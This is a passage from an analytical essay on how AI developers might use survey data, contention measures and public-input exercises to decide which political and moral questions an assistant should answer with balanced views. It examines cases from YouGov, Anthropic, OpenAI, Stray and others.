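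The choice depends on how bad each error is. Let q be the probability that a question really is divisive, given the available data. Let O be the cost of giving an opinion on a divisive question, and W the cost of withholding one needlessly. Withholding is the better choice when

q × O > (1 − q) × W, or equivalently q > W / (W + O)

If wrongly giving an opinion is four times as bad as wrongly withholding one, the assistant should withhold whenever q is above 20%. If the two errors are equally bad, it should withhold only when q is above 50%. Survey data can help estimate q, but they can't determine the ratio of O to W. Someone who worries about one assistant nudging millions of people in the same direction will want a high O, while someone tired of evasive chatbots will want a high W.

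Sampling error matters near the threshold. If 85% of a random sample of 1,000 people give the same answer, the usual margin of error is about 2 points, so contention could be between about 0.45 and 0.57. The gap between groups is even less certain. With two groups of 100 people, each evenly split on the question, the margin of error on the gap is about 14 points, so a rule triggered by a 10-point gap would often be triggered by chance.

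YouGov's *Characterizing Survey Results* (2024) provides some evidence of when ordinary people consider two groups to be in agreement or divided. In April 2024, it showed 1,151 American adults imaginary poll results for two unnamed groups. For each result, respondents judged separately whether the groups agreed, disagreed, were united or were divided on the policy. The gap and contention columns below are additional calculations, and contention assumes groups of equal size.

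| Support in each group | Gap | Contention | Agree | Disagree | United | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 1 | 27% | 46% | 25% | 57% |
| 70% and 30% | 40 points | 1 | 13% | 67% | 9% | 72% |
| 90% and 10% | 80 points | 1 | 18% | 67% | 15% | 69% |
| 90% and 50% | 40 points | 0.84 | 28% | 52% | 17% | 58% |
| 90% and 65% | 25 points | 0.70 | 44% | 38% | 29% | 44% |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 0.51 | 70% | 19% | 61% | 23% |

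The first and last results have the same 10-point gap, but 46% of people saw disagreement in the first (55% and 45%) and only 19% did in the last (90% and 80%). This is another reason not to use the gap alone. Contention doesn't match people's descriptions perfectly either. It is 1 for each of the first three results, yet far fewer people saw disagreement in the first than in the other two.

People switch from seeing agreement between groups to seeing division somewhere near 90% and 65%. At those levels, more people said that the groups agreed than said that they disagreed, but more also called them divided than united. Question C from the previous section, with 95% and 65%, is very close to this point. A contention threshold of 0.5 would make C contested, but it would also just barely make the 90% and 80% result contested, which most Americans call agreement. If the aim were to match these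 descriptions, a threshold of about 0.7, or a 77–23 split, would fit better.

A companion YouGov poll supports a lower threshold. It found that most Americans consider 90% support an "overwhelming majority" but don't consider 70% one. If an assistant should give its opinion only where there is an overwhelming majority, a 90–10 split would be a safe starting point, which would put the contention threshold at 0.36. The public's use of words therefore supports thresholds from about 0.36, if the standard is near-unanimity, to 0.7, if it is agreement.

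These polls are a rough guide at best. The respondents were all Americans, and they answered questions about how to describe results, not about when an AI model should withhold opinions. Their answers also varied with education. According to YouGov, 80% of people with college degrees said that groups at 90% and 80% agree, compared with 64% of people without. 22% of all respondents said that groups at 90% and 10% don't disagree, so some presumably misread the question or understood "disagree" in an unusual way.

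### Predicting the answers to questions nobody has asked

When no survey question matches, a language model can predict how people would answer. Suh and colleagues trained models to do this. The models take a question and a description of a group, such as people who live in the American South, and give a probability for each answer. Training moves these probabilities closer to the share of the group that chose each answer.

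The error measure was the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many answers would have to move to match the real distribution and how far along the scale. On questions from surveys outside the training data, the trained models' average error was between 0.094 and 0.106. Guessing equal shares for every answer gave 0.178, and a fresh sample of real respondents gave 0.031. The trained models therefore closed about half of the gap between those two figures, or slightly more. The predictions also improved for groups that were absent from the training data, including all the age groups.

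That study used models from 2023 and 2024, but newer models still fall well short of a proper survey. Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models, without special training, on 961 questions from older surveys. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was as informative as 23 respondents, and GPT-6 Astra was as informative as 21. On 250 questions from polls conducted after all the models had finished training, the models were as informative as 7 to 49 respondents. Those polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

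If 85% of people agree on a question, a random sample of 23 will typically miss that figure by about 7 points. The estimate could easily be 78%, which gives a contention of 0.69, or 92%, which gives 0.29. A prediction this rough can separate an even split from near-unanimity, but it can't reliably place a question near the threshold on the correct side.

The errors are also uneven, with the worst tenth of questions accounting for half of the best model's squared error. Checking one model against another doesn't help much, because when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. All sixteen models together were only as informative as 25 respondents.

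Real answers help far more. Bang and colleagues show that a model worth r respondents can supplement a small survey of n people:

estimate = (n × survey result + r × prediction) / (n + r)

If 80% of 100 people surveyed answer yes, and a model that is as accurate as a survey of 23 people predicts 90%, then weighting the two figures by number of people gives an estimate of about 82%. This estimate is as accurate on average as a survey of 123 people. A developer could use this method for questions that users often ask but pollsters don't.

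Predictions are most useful for groups. For subgroups of Americans, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as useful as answers from 27 members of the group when it had only the question, and from 163 when the researchers also gave it the real result for the whole population. Most of the improvement comes from arithmetic. If the model predicts 60% for everyone and 70% for Party 1, but a survey finds 52% for everyone, adding the predicted 10-point difference to the survey result gives 62% for Party 1. Whatever made the model's prediction too high for the whole population probably made it too high for Party 1 too, and the subtraction removes that shared error. So a developer could survey the whole population and use the model to predict how each group differs from it, without paying for a large sample of every group.

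The same approach can make use of some of the near matches that the program should reject. The answer to a related question is a poor substitute for the answer to the user's question, but it can be good evidence for predicting it. On weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were worth about 31 respondents without such evidence, about 39 when it was shown the real results of three other questions from the same survey, and about 51 when it was shown half the survey.

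Underestimating the spread of opinion is an especially dangerous error for this rule. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of real people in twelve countries and asked the models to answer World Values Survey questions as those people would. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained on answers from the same survey, produced only half of the real spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation. For Nigeria, it produced 11% of the real spread.

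On a yes-or-no question, contention is four times the square of the standard deviation, so a model that predicts half the real spread predicts a quarter of the real contention. An evenly divided population would then have a predicted contention of 0.25, about the same as a 93–7 split, and the assistant would give its opinion despite the even division. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Ziaei's test used scales and only six questions. Predicting group shares directly, as Suh and colleagues do, should avoid some of the problem, because the training rewards models for reproducing the minority's share as well as the majority's. But when Ziaei rewarded a small model for matching the distribution of answers, the spread of its predictions fell to 21% of the real spread.

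The wording of the prompt may also matter. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and reported that results were severely sensitive to prompt wording and weak for subgroups. Bang and colleagues found that rewording made little difference to average accuracy. These findings can both be true if rewording changes the errors on individual questions but not the average, but those changes would still be a problem for a rule that classifies individual questions.

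A developer could reasonably have the assistant follow a prediction only when it is far above or below the threshold. When a prediction is near the threshold, the assistant would withhold its opinion for now, and the developer would add the question to the next survey.

### The model's own uncertainty

It would take less work to skip the prediction and measure the model's confidence in its own answer. If the model assigns similar probabilities to yes and no, perhaps people are divided on the question too.

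The early evidence was discouraging. In 2023, Rystrøm tested this on Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on crowdsourced moral judgments. Rystrøm turned questions on social issues from iSideWith into statements, such as "Hate speech should be protected under the First Amendment", and had another model write variations of each one. Delphi gave a probability for "yes", "no" and "neutral". Rystrøm measured its uncertainty by normalized entropy:

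uncertainty = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ 3

Delphi's uncertainty is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all three are equally likely. It had no detectable relation to contention among iSideWith's users (p = 0.37). Delphi was confident about most statements, including highly contentious ones. Its answers were closest to those of Democrats and furthest from those of Republicans, with the whole population in between. An assistant that relied on Delphi's uncertainty to decide when to withhold opinions would have given opinions on many divisive questions, and those opinions would have leaned towards the Democrats.

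Delphi was a specialised model, and iSideWith's users are probably younger, richer and better educated than Americans in general. A year later, Moore and colleagues got a more promising result with general-purpose models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o. They used more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics to measure how consistent each model's answers were across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia.

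But GPT-4 had sorted the topics into controversial and uncontroversial. Human raters broadly agreed with its labels, though how controversial a question sounds is different from how many people are on each side. The study therefore relates the consistency of some models to the labels of another, and does not test either against survey results.

Using a model's inconsistency to decide which topics are contested could also bring back the judgment of the company that trained it, while appearing to be a neutral measurement. The chat models, which had extra training to become assistants, were more consistent on some topics than others. The base models, which did not have that training, were about equally consistent on everything. If a company has trained its model to hedge about euthanasia, the model may give inconsistent answers about euthanasia for that reason.

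It makes more sense to ask the model how people would answer a question than how confident it is in its own answer, because even a perfect measure of its confidence wouldn't capture how much people disagree. People can be evenly divided on a question even though each of them is certain, and a model can be confident in its answer while predicting that half the country would reject it.

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) had models score the acceptability of moral issues in different countries. They then checked whether the scores varied most on the issues that divide countries most in two surveys. None of the correlations was statistically significant. The models understated the disagreement everywhere, and two of them ranked homosexuality among the most agreed-upon issues, although it was among the most divisive in both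 surveys.

The paper appeared in 2025, but its models were tiny and mostly several years old. They were versions of GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM and a Qwen model, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Their failure is weak evidence about current models, which can predict survey results as accurately as a small poll.

### The 2023 public constitution

The closest working precedent for the whole procedure is a 2023 exercise that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing the better of two responses. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, the organisers invited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to help pick rules for a chatbot.

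Participants used Polis, an open-source tool, to vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. They agreed on most statements, but Polis identified two opinion groups.

Polis finds these groups from the votes, without asking anyone about party or religion. According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), it starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Since nobody votes on everything, it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then places everyone on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people differ most, and groups people who are close together. A different method might have found different groups. The paper points out that principal component analysis was not designed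 for yes-or-no data, and that the usual way of grouping people on the map is not obviously right for this purpose.

Polis also has a way to find statements that every group supports, which its users call group-aware or group-informed consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will (2025)* describes such statements as ones with a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. The score multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

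group-aware consensus = Π (agree votes in group + 1) / (all votes in group + 2)

The symbol Π means that the groups' fractions are multiplied together. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from being treated as certainty. If only two members of a group have voted and both agree, the group's fraction is 3/4 instead of 1.

Suppose 90 of 100 voters in a large group support a statement, but only 6 of 20 in a small group do. Overall support is 80%, and the score is 91/102 × 7/22 = 0.28. If 75 of the 100 and 15 of the 20 support another statement, its overall support is lower, at 75%, but its score is higher, at 76/102 × 16/22 = 0.54. Selecting principles by this score favours the second statement, because a large group can't get a statement selected by its size alone. Anthropic's document gives the final list of 75 principles, but not the cut-off or the edits that turned statements into principles.

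A rule could use the same score to identify contested questions. A low score can mean either that the groups are divided or that they all reject the statement, so the program should score both "yes" and "no" and treat the question as contested if neither score is high. Without the small adjustments for sample size, the higher score is 0.25 for questions A and D from the previous section, 0.09 for B and 0.62 for C. With a threshold of 0.5, C would be settled and the rest contested.

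The score falls as the number of groups rises, even when the level of support in each group stays the same. Two groups with 85% support each give a score of 0.72, while five such groups give 0.44. A developer who used the score would have to fix the number of groups or adjust the threshold.

Participants in the 2023 exercise said how a chatbot should behave in general, but the exercise did not measure disagreement on particular questions. Their answers show some public support for balance. One principle favours the response that gives balanced information reflecting all sides, and another favours the one that best acknowledges more than one correct answer. Anthropic noted that the public's list focused more on objectivity and impartiality than its own constitution did. A third principle favours the response most grounded in facts, but the list does not specify which questions call for all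 sides and which call for a plain answer. Developers could use survey data to decide this, applying the principle about balance to questions above the threshold and leaving the assistant free to answer the others.

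## What could opinion data do better than a company's own judgment?

A company can publish its rules on opinions without survey data, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the published text as a public reference point for understanding and criticising the company's approach. But rules written in general terms don't let outsiders check particular decisions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) quotes the Spec's line "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" and acknowledges that people who interpret it differently would rank the same answers differently.

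A rule based on survey data leaves less room for interpretation than a company's own judgment. If the company publishes the survey item, the results and the threshold, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the company followed its rule. Critics can still object to the survey or the threshold.

The rule also applies to causes the staff like and causes they dislike, so a 60–40 question is contested whichever side they are on. Without the rule, a company whose staff mostly agree could easily treat such a question as settled when they are in the majority and as open when they are in the minority, because people who feel strongly about an issue often think the answer is obvious.

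### Government pressure

Companies also have to worry about what governments want. For example, President Trump signed a White House order on neutral AI on July 23, 2025. He explained it at an AI summit that day by saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025).

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. The models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), in which the order includes concepts such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". The order does not regulate what companies sell to private customers. If an agency ends a contract because a model breaks these principles, and the company has had a reasonable time to fix the problem, the company pays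 the cost of taking the model out of service.

The order gives no general test for recognising an ideological dogma, and its examples all concern left-wing bias. A company that decides case by case therefore risks criticism either way. People may suspect it of giving in to the government if its assistant stops defending diversity programmes, and the government may blame its staff's politics if the assistant keeps defending them.

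A survey rule would give the company a better answer to both accusations. Stray and colleagues include diversity efforts at work and affirmative action among 20 issues that they think divide Americans most. If surveys confirm this, the assistant would withhold its opinion on both issues, so it wouldn't attack diversity programmes either.

The rule would also make it harder for the company to give in to officials quietly. Suppose officials want the assistant to take their side on a question that divides people 55–45, which has a contention of 0.99. The company could raise the threshold above 0.99, but then the assistant would give opinions on almost everything. Otherwise the company would have to make an exception, which anyone could find by comparing the assistant's answers with the published figures. Publishing the rule might also help the company comply with the order, which directs officials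 to let companies show their neutrality by disclosing specifications, evaluations and similar documents.

This protection has limits. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is at least partly a question of fact, and a rule that sets aside questions of fact can't help the company with it. A government that spends enough on AI can also demand an exception, which the rule would expose but couldn't prevent.

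### Misjudging how divided people are

Even staff who face no pressure and try to be fair may be wrong about how divided the public is. Steiglechner, Smaldino and Merico (2025), in *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization*, start from earlier evidence that strong partisans often see more polarization than centrists do. They suggest that people judge how far away an opinion is by comparing it with the differences they are used to within their own group. On a single issue, their model is

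perceived distance = actual distance / standard deviation of opinions in one's own group

Suppose two people's opinions are 2 points apart on a five-point scale. If opinions in the first person's group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the second person's view seems 4 standard deviations away. If opinions in the second person's group have a standard deviation of 1, the first person's view seems only 2 standard deviations away. The same disagreement therefore seems twice as large to the person from the more uniform group.

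The researchers applied a version of this model to Germans' answers to two questions about climate change, one on its causes and one on how worried they were. The answers came from the 2016–17, 2021 and 2023 rounds of the European Social Survey. Between the first two rounds, Green party supporters became more alike in their views. Under the model, this would make the rest of the country's views seem further from their own, even if nobody else changed their mind.

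Actual disagreement among Germans rose in each round. If people had kept judging distances by the variation in their groups in 2016–17, they would have seen a similar rise of about 10% by 2023. If they had continually adjusted to their groups, they would have seen a larger rise by 2021 but almost no change between 2021 and 2023. The direction of the error varied over time and between parties, so a company couldn't correct for it by assuming that its staff always exaggerate.

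Steiglechner and colleagues calculated these perceptions from the model rather than asking Germans how divided they thought their country was. The model also describes how far apart opinions seem, whereas contention depends on how many people are on each side. The model therefore doesn't show that staff at an AI company would put the wrong questions on a list, but it does give a plausible reason why like-minded staff could sincerely misjudge a disagreement and why a survey would be a useful check.

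### Answers that both sides approve of

Surveys can also test whether withholding an opinion works, by asking people on each side what they think of the answer. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a definition of neutrality that depends on such a test. Stray rejects defining a neutral assistant as one that never changes anyone's mind, because good arguments sometimes should change people's minds, and a model trained to have no effect might hide those arguments or even lie.

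Stray proposes a standard called maximum equal approval for controversial topics. The same percentage of people on each side should say that the assistant's answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible.

The 2026 study by Stray and colleagues makes this precise. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval scores that two opposing sides give an answer. They first discard every answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other answer scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the one with the smallest difference between the two scores:

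neutral answer = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

Equal scores aren't enough, because an answer that scores 0.3 with both sides is worse for everyone than one that scores 0.7 with both. If small changes to an answer can shift approval slightly in either direction, and each side has some answers that it likes more than the other side does, there is exactly one point on the frontier where the scores are equal. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers, so they choose the one closest to that point.

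For each of the 20 issues, the researchers took ten questions based on Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly worded on both sides. They collected eight answers to each question. Five came from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, which were given hardly any instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which were an argument for each side and a balanced answer.

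The 7,434 participants, recruited in the United States, each stated their position on four randomly chosen issues and read one AI answer on each. They didn't know which model had written the answer or how the researchers had prompted the model. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which gave 208,152 ratings in total. The researchers converted these to a scale from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree".

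The table shows average approval over all 20 issues. The "conservative side" means the people who took the more conservative position on each issue, whatever their general politics. The last column shows how often each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Closest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
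| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Four of the five models gave default answers that were more popular with liberals than with conservatives. This helps explain why conservatives might suspect that the companies' staff put their politics into the models, though it doesn't prove that they did. Grok's default answers scored almost the same on average with each side, and so did the balanced answers, but both sides liked the balanced answers more. Despite Grok's similar averages, the two sides' ratings of its answers differed widely on some topics. Its answers were more popular with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation.

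Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70 with both sides, while those on abortion and healthcare scored lower. The researchers describe these as high rates of approval, which seems generous. The scores are averages, not percentages of people who approved, and 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" while 0.75 means "agree", so 0.60 is closer to neutral than to agreement.

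The comparison with one-sided answers is more impressive. Average approval fell by 0.06, or about 8%, when GPT switched from taking a person's side to giving a balanced answer, but rose by 0.21 when it switched from opposing the person. On an evenly divided issue, balanced answers would therefore lower approval slightly among half of the users and raise it much more among the other half.

These averages also imply a threshold, although the researchers don't calculate one. Suppose an assistant wants the highest average approval among its users and is deciding whether to side with the majority or give a balanced answer. If L is what the majority loses from balance, and G is what the minority gains, then balance is better as long as the majority's share is below

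G / (G + L) = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.06) = 78%

A 78–22 split has a contention of 0.69, close to the threshold of about 0.7 suggested by YouGov's polls on when Americans think two groups agree. The match may be a coincidence, and the calculation assumes that people would react to answers about lopsided questions as they do to answers about divided ones. It is also designed for high average approval rather than equal approval. Still, it shows how a developer could base the threshold on people's reactions to answers instead of choosing it by intuition.

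The study's results are also a reason to look at issues one at a time. In a statistical map of participants' positions, views on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to the main divide between liberals and conservatives. Most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others. A company that thinks only in terms of left and right could easily misjudge where people stand on these questions. The left–right divide still mattered, because liberal positions on different issues tended to go together.

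### Measuring reactions instead of opinions

Balanced answers lost very different amounts of approval on different issues. On abortion, they lost 26% of approval among conservatives compared with answers that took the conservative side. On shifting money from the police to social services, they lost 14% among liberals. According to Stray and colleagues, these people disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

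The researchers note that this loss can measure how controversial an issue is. A developer could therefore classify questions by how people react to answers rather than by their opinions on issues. It would show people on each side a balanced answer and one that agrees with them, then treat the question as contested if they approve of the two answers at very different rates.

This measure should reflect how much people care about the issue, which contention does not. The test also uses answers an assistant might give, so it is closer to the decision the company has to make.

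But a large loss can also be a reason not to withhold an opinion, because it means many people dislike the balanced answer. In the formula above, if the majority's loss doubles to 0.12 while the minority's gain stays the same, siding with the majority becomes more popular once the majority reaches 64%, rather than 78%. The more controversial a question is by this measure, the sooner an assistant seeking average approval would take the majority's side. That would be a strange way to handle a question like abortion, and a more sensible rule would compare how the less satisfied side rates each answer. In the study, that side rates one-sided answers about 0.47 and balanced answers 0.68, so this rule would clearly favor balance.

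The result would also depend on whether the developer asks people if they approve of an answer or if they consider it fair. Approval fell by up to 26% on some issues, but agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than 2% on average. People can dislike a balanced answer and still consider it fair, so a developer who measured perceived fairness would find much less controversy than one who measured approval.

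Cost is another problem. About 186 people rated each kind of answer on each issue, roughly 93 from each side. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error on one side's loss is about 0.09, larger than the average loss of 0.06. The study could detect the strong reaction to abortion, but ranking ordinary issues reliably would take many more people. Reusing an existing survey question costs almost nothing, and the results don't depend on how well a model wrote the answers.

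No one has yet shown that either kind of data can identify the issues on which a model should withhold its opinion, which matters most for the proposal. Stray and colleagues chose all 20 issues because they were divisive, so their study can't show whether survey data would have picked the right ones. The study also included no settled questions for comparison. People might find a balanced answer about whether to preserve national parks evasive, or they might like it as much as a balanced answer on a divisive issue. If they liked it as much, approval would give little reason to have a threshold.

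A better test would take perhaps 100 survey items, from nearly unanimous to evenly divided, and have people rate a plain answer and a balanced answer to each. If the rule works, people should prefer plain answers when there is little disagreement and balanced ones when there is a lot, and the level of disagreement where the preference changes would be a natural threshold for giving balanced answers. It would also help to include questions that a company's staff and the survey data classify differently, because only on those could the data improve on the company's judgment.

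### OpenAI's 2025 exercise

A company can also consult the public and still make the decision itself. For its collective alignment exercise in 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and showed each person 5 to 20 prompts that people might reasonably want answered differently. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

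OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Spec because the model had already been trained on human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

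Researchers and a second automated process then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company reviewed internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new version allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them.

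OpenAI didn't adopt everything participants wanted. Many favoured political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that people ranking a few answers may not fully consider such risks.

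This is a reasonable compromise for rules about dangerous behaviour, because someone choosing between two campaign messages has no reason to think about what would happen if a model wrote millions of them. It is less convincing for deciding where to withhold opinions, because much of the worry there is that the company's own preferences will determine the result, and internal review lets them influence it. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the exercise's limitations, because people may find the automated steps hard to understand. It also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

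The exercise did produce some direct evidence about withholding opinions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes criteria that participants rated or wrote for individual prompts. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants favoured giving arguments for and against so that users could reach their own conclusions, and opposed taking a clear, one-sided stance. Another criterion was that the answer should stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming.

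A developer could ask people directly whether an assistant should give its opinion on a question, instead of inferring their wishes from how divided they are. But people may want an assistant to be neutral only when they expect it to disagree with them, so the developer would need to check whether both sides of the question give the same reply.

The criteria also show how much can depend on the way researchers combine people's views. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full list includes criteria favouring a clear moral objection and criteria favouring a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The researchers reduced each list to a few highly rated criteria that don't conflict. The short list for this prompt includes challenging sexist stereotypes but leaves out both the moral objection and the neutral tone. Hitzig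 and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants, and that different prompts, populations and methods of combining views would give different results.

### The choices that remain

A serious objection to using opinion data at all is that people still have to choose the population, the groups and the threshold, and the company could use those choices to get the list it already wanted. The natural reply is that these choices are few and public, whereas a company that judges 1,000 topics makes 1,000 decisions, most of which outsiders never see.

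The reply works well for the threshold. The YouGov polls supported values from about 0.36 to 0.7, which correspond to majorities of 90% and 77%. If everyone accepts that range, the choice of threshold affects only questions with majorities between 77% and 90%, because any threshold in the range would count questions with smaller majorities as contested and exclude those with larger ones. The company could publish the list at both ends of the range, so people could see which questions depend on its choice.

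A company can still choose a public threshold to serve its own interests. Question C, on which 80% of people answer yes, has a contention of 0.64. A company that wants its assistant to take a side on C can set the threshold at 0.7 and cite the polls in its defence. The simplest protection is to choose the threshold before anyone has calculated which questions it affects. Stray and colleagues defend equal approval with a similar idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their position in society, so that they can't tailor the principles to their advantage.

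The choice of groups also has a limited effect if the rule mainly tests for contention, because an evenly divided question is contested however the company groups people. The choice matters when most of the population agrees but a small group doesn't, as in the earlier example of a religious minority. A company that compares only political parties would miss that group, whose members would have good reason to complain. But they could point to the published list and ask the company to add them.

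The reply is weakest for the survey items, because choosing them takes many decisions. For gun control alone, Stray and colleagues found three questions that pollsters had asked in 9, 14 and 39 surveys respectively. They chose the most common one, partly because they judged that it best captured the main disagreement, and then adapted its wording. Someone has to make a similar decision on every topic. A rule such as always using the most common question would leave less room for judgment but would sometimes select a poor question. Matching users' messages to survey items involves even more decisions, which a program makes and the public can't see unless the company publishes its records.

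Technical details can matter too. When Hitzig and colleagues score an answer against the full list of criteria, they multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters therefore gets twice the weight of one with a single rater and the same average rating. Multiplying by the number of raters instead would give it 16 times the weight. The formula is public, but few people would notice it or know what to object to.

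Having only a few choices also gives outsiders more reason to try to influence each one. A government that wants to influence an assistant topic by topic has to win many separate arguments, but changing the population or the threshold affects every topic at once. The company could reduce this risk by letting an outside body set the rule and by announcing changes well before they take effect. Otherwise, the company could revise the threshold as easily as OpenAI revises the Model Spec.

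On balance, the reply rebuts the charge that a survey rule is just company judgment presented as something else. For an evenly divided question, no plausible threshold or choice of groups would let the assistant give its opinion, whatever the staff think. A company working from its own judgment doesn't have that constraint. Whether the constraint would make people trust the assistant more is a separate question. Stray and colleagues found that people who approved of an answer also tended to trust the AI that gave it, but they didn't ask about trust in the procedure for deciding which questions get a balanced answer.

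Publishing the rule helps least with the choice of population. Moving the threshold across its whole range affects a limited set of questions, but switching to another country's data can turn near-unanimity into an even split or near-unanimity on the opposite side. People in a country the survey left out can check every step of the calculation and still have no reason to accept the result.

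## Whose opinions should be counted?

Rystrøm points out that gun control divides Americans but Danes barely debate it. Any measure of disagreement depends on whose opinions are counted, so the developer has to choose a population before calculating it.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) compares American and Australian opinion on guns. When a survey asked Americans whether it was more important to protect the right to own guns or to control gun ownership, 47% chose the right to own guns, which gives a contention of almost 1. Republicans and Democrats were 60 points apart, at 81% and 21%. Australia passed strict gun laws after a mass shooting in 1996, and 20 years later 85% of Australians said the laws were about right or not strong enough. Even if everyone else thought the laws too strong, contention would be only 0.51.

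The surveys asked different questions, so these figures are only roughly comparable. An Australian who says "about right" is endorsing much stricter laws than an American who gives the same answer. Denmark may pose a different problem, because pollsters have little reason to ask about something hardly anyone debates, and a question can be missing from the bank of survey items because people agree about it.

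On some moral questions, majorities in different countries take opposite sides. In surveys published in 2023, the Pew Research Center asked people in 32 countries and territories whether they favoured allowing same-sex couples to marry legally. Support was highest in Sweden and lowest in Nigeria.

| Country | In favour | Contention |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 92% | 0.29 |
| United States | 63% | 0.93 |
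| India | 53% | 1.00 |
| Nigeria | 2% | 0.08 |

The contention scores are additional calculations that treat everyone who wasn't in favour as opposed. With a threshold of 0.5, the question is contested in the United States and India. It is settled in Sweden and Nigeria, but in opposite directions.

### Three policies for a global assistant

A company with users in all four countries could keep a single list of contested questions based on worldwide opinion. Which questions were on the list would depend largely on how the company weighted the countries. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues note that two populations can each largely agree among themselves but be highly contentious when combined. If Sweden and Nigeria count equally, 47% of the combined population favours same-sex marriage and contention is almost 1. Nigeria has more than 20 times as many people as Sweden, so if every person counts equally,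 support is about 6%, contention is 0.22 and the question is settled.

A worldwide list would also miss most national disputes. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's population is evenly divided over whether one of its regions should become independent, and nobody elsewhere has a view. Two people conflict only if both have a view, so worldwide contention is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The assistant would therefore be free to take a side in a dispute that might be causing serious conflict within the country.

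Users around the world may already be getting nearly the same defaults. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from American, Chinese and French companies for their views on 20 topics. Most of the models leaned towards progressive and collectivist positions, and the norms of a company's home country did not appear to affect its models' answers. The models are now old, and the researchers chose the topics themselves, but the result suggests that building assistants in different countries doesn't by itself make them reflect local opinion.

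The second policy is to keep a list for each country. This would catch national disputes, but it would be awkward for same-sex marriage. The rule allows the assistant to give its opinion on a settled question, even if that opinion differs from the majority's. An assistant that favours same-sex marriage would therefore agree with 92% of Swedes and contradict nearly every Nigerian. If the developer made it follow local opinion instead, someone who moved from Lagos to Stockholm would get the opposite answer to the same moral question.

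A better version would let the assistant give its opinion only where a large majority shares it. The assistant could then say in Sweden that it favours same-sex marriage, but would withhold its opinion in Nigeria. It would never say opposite things in two countries. However, it would still be more outspoken in one than in the other, and people in the local minority would have the same complaint as before.

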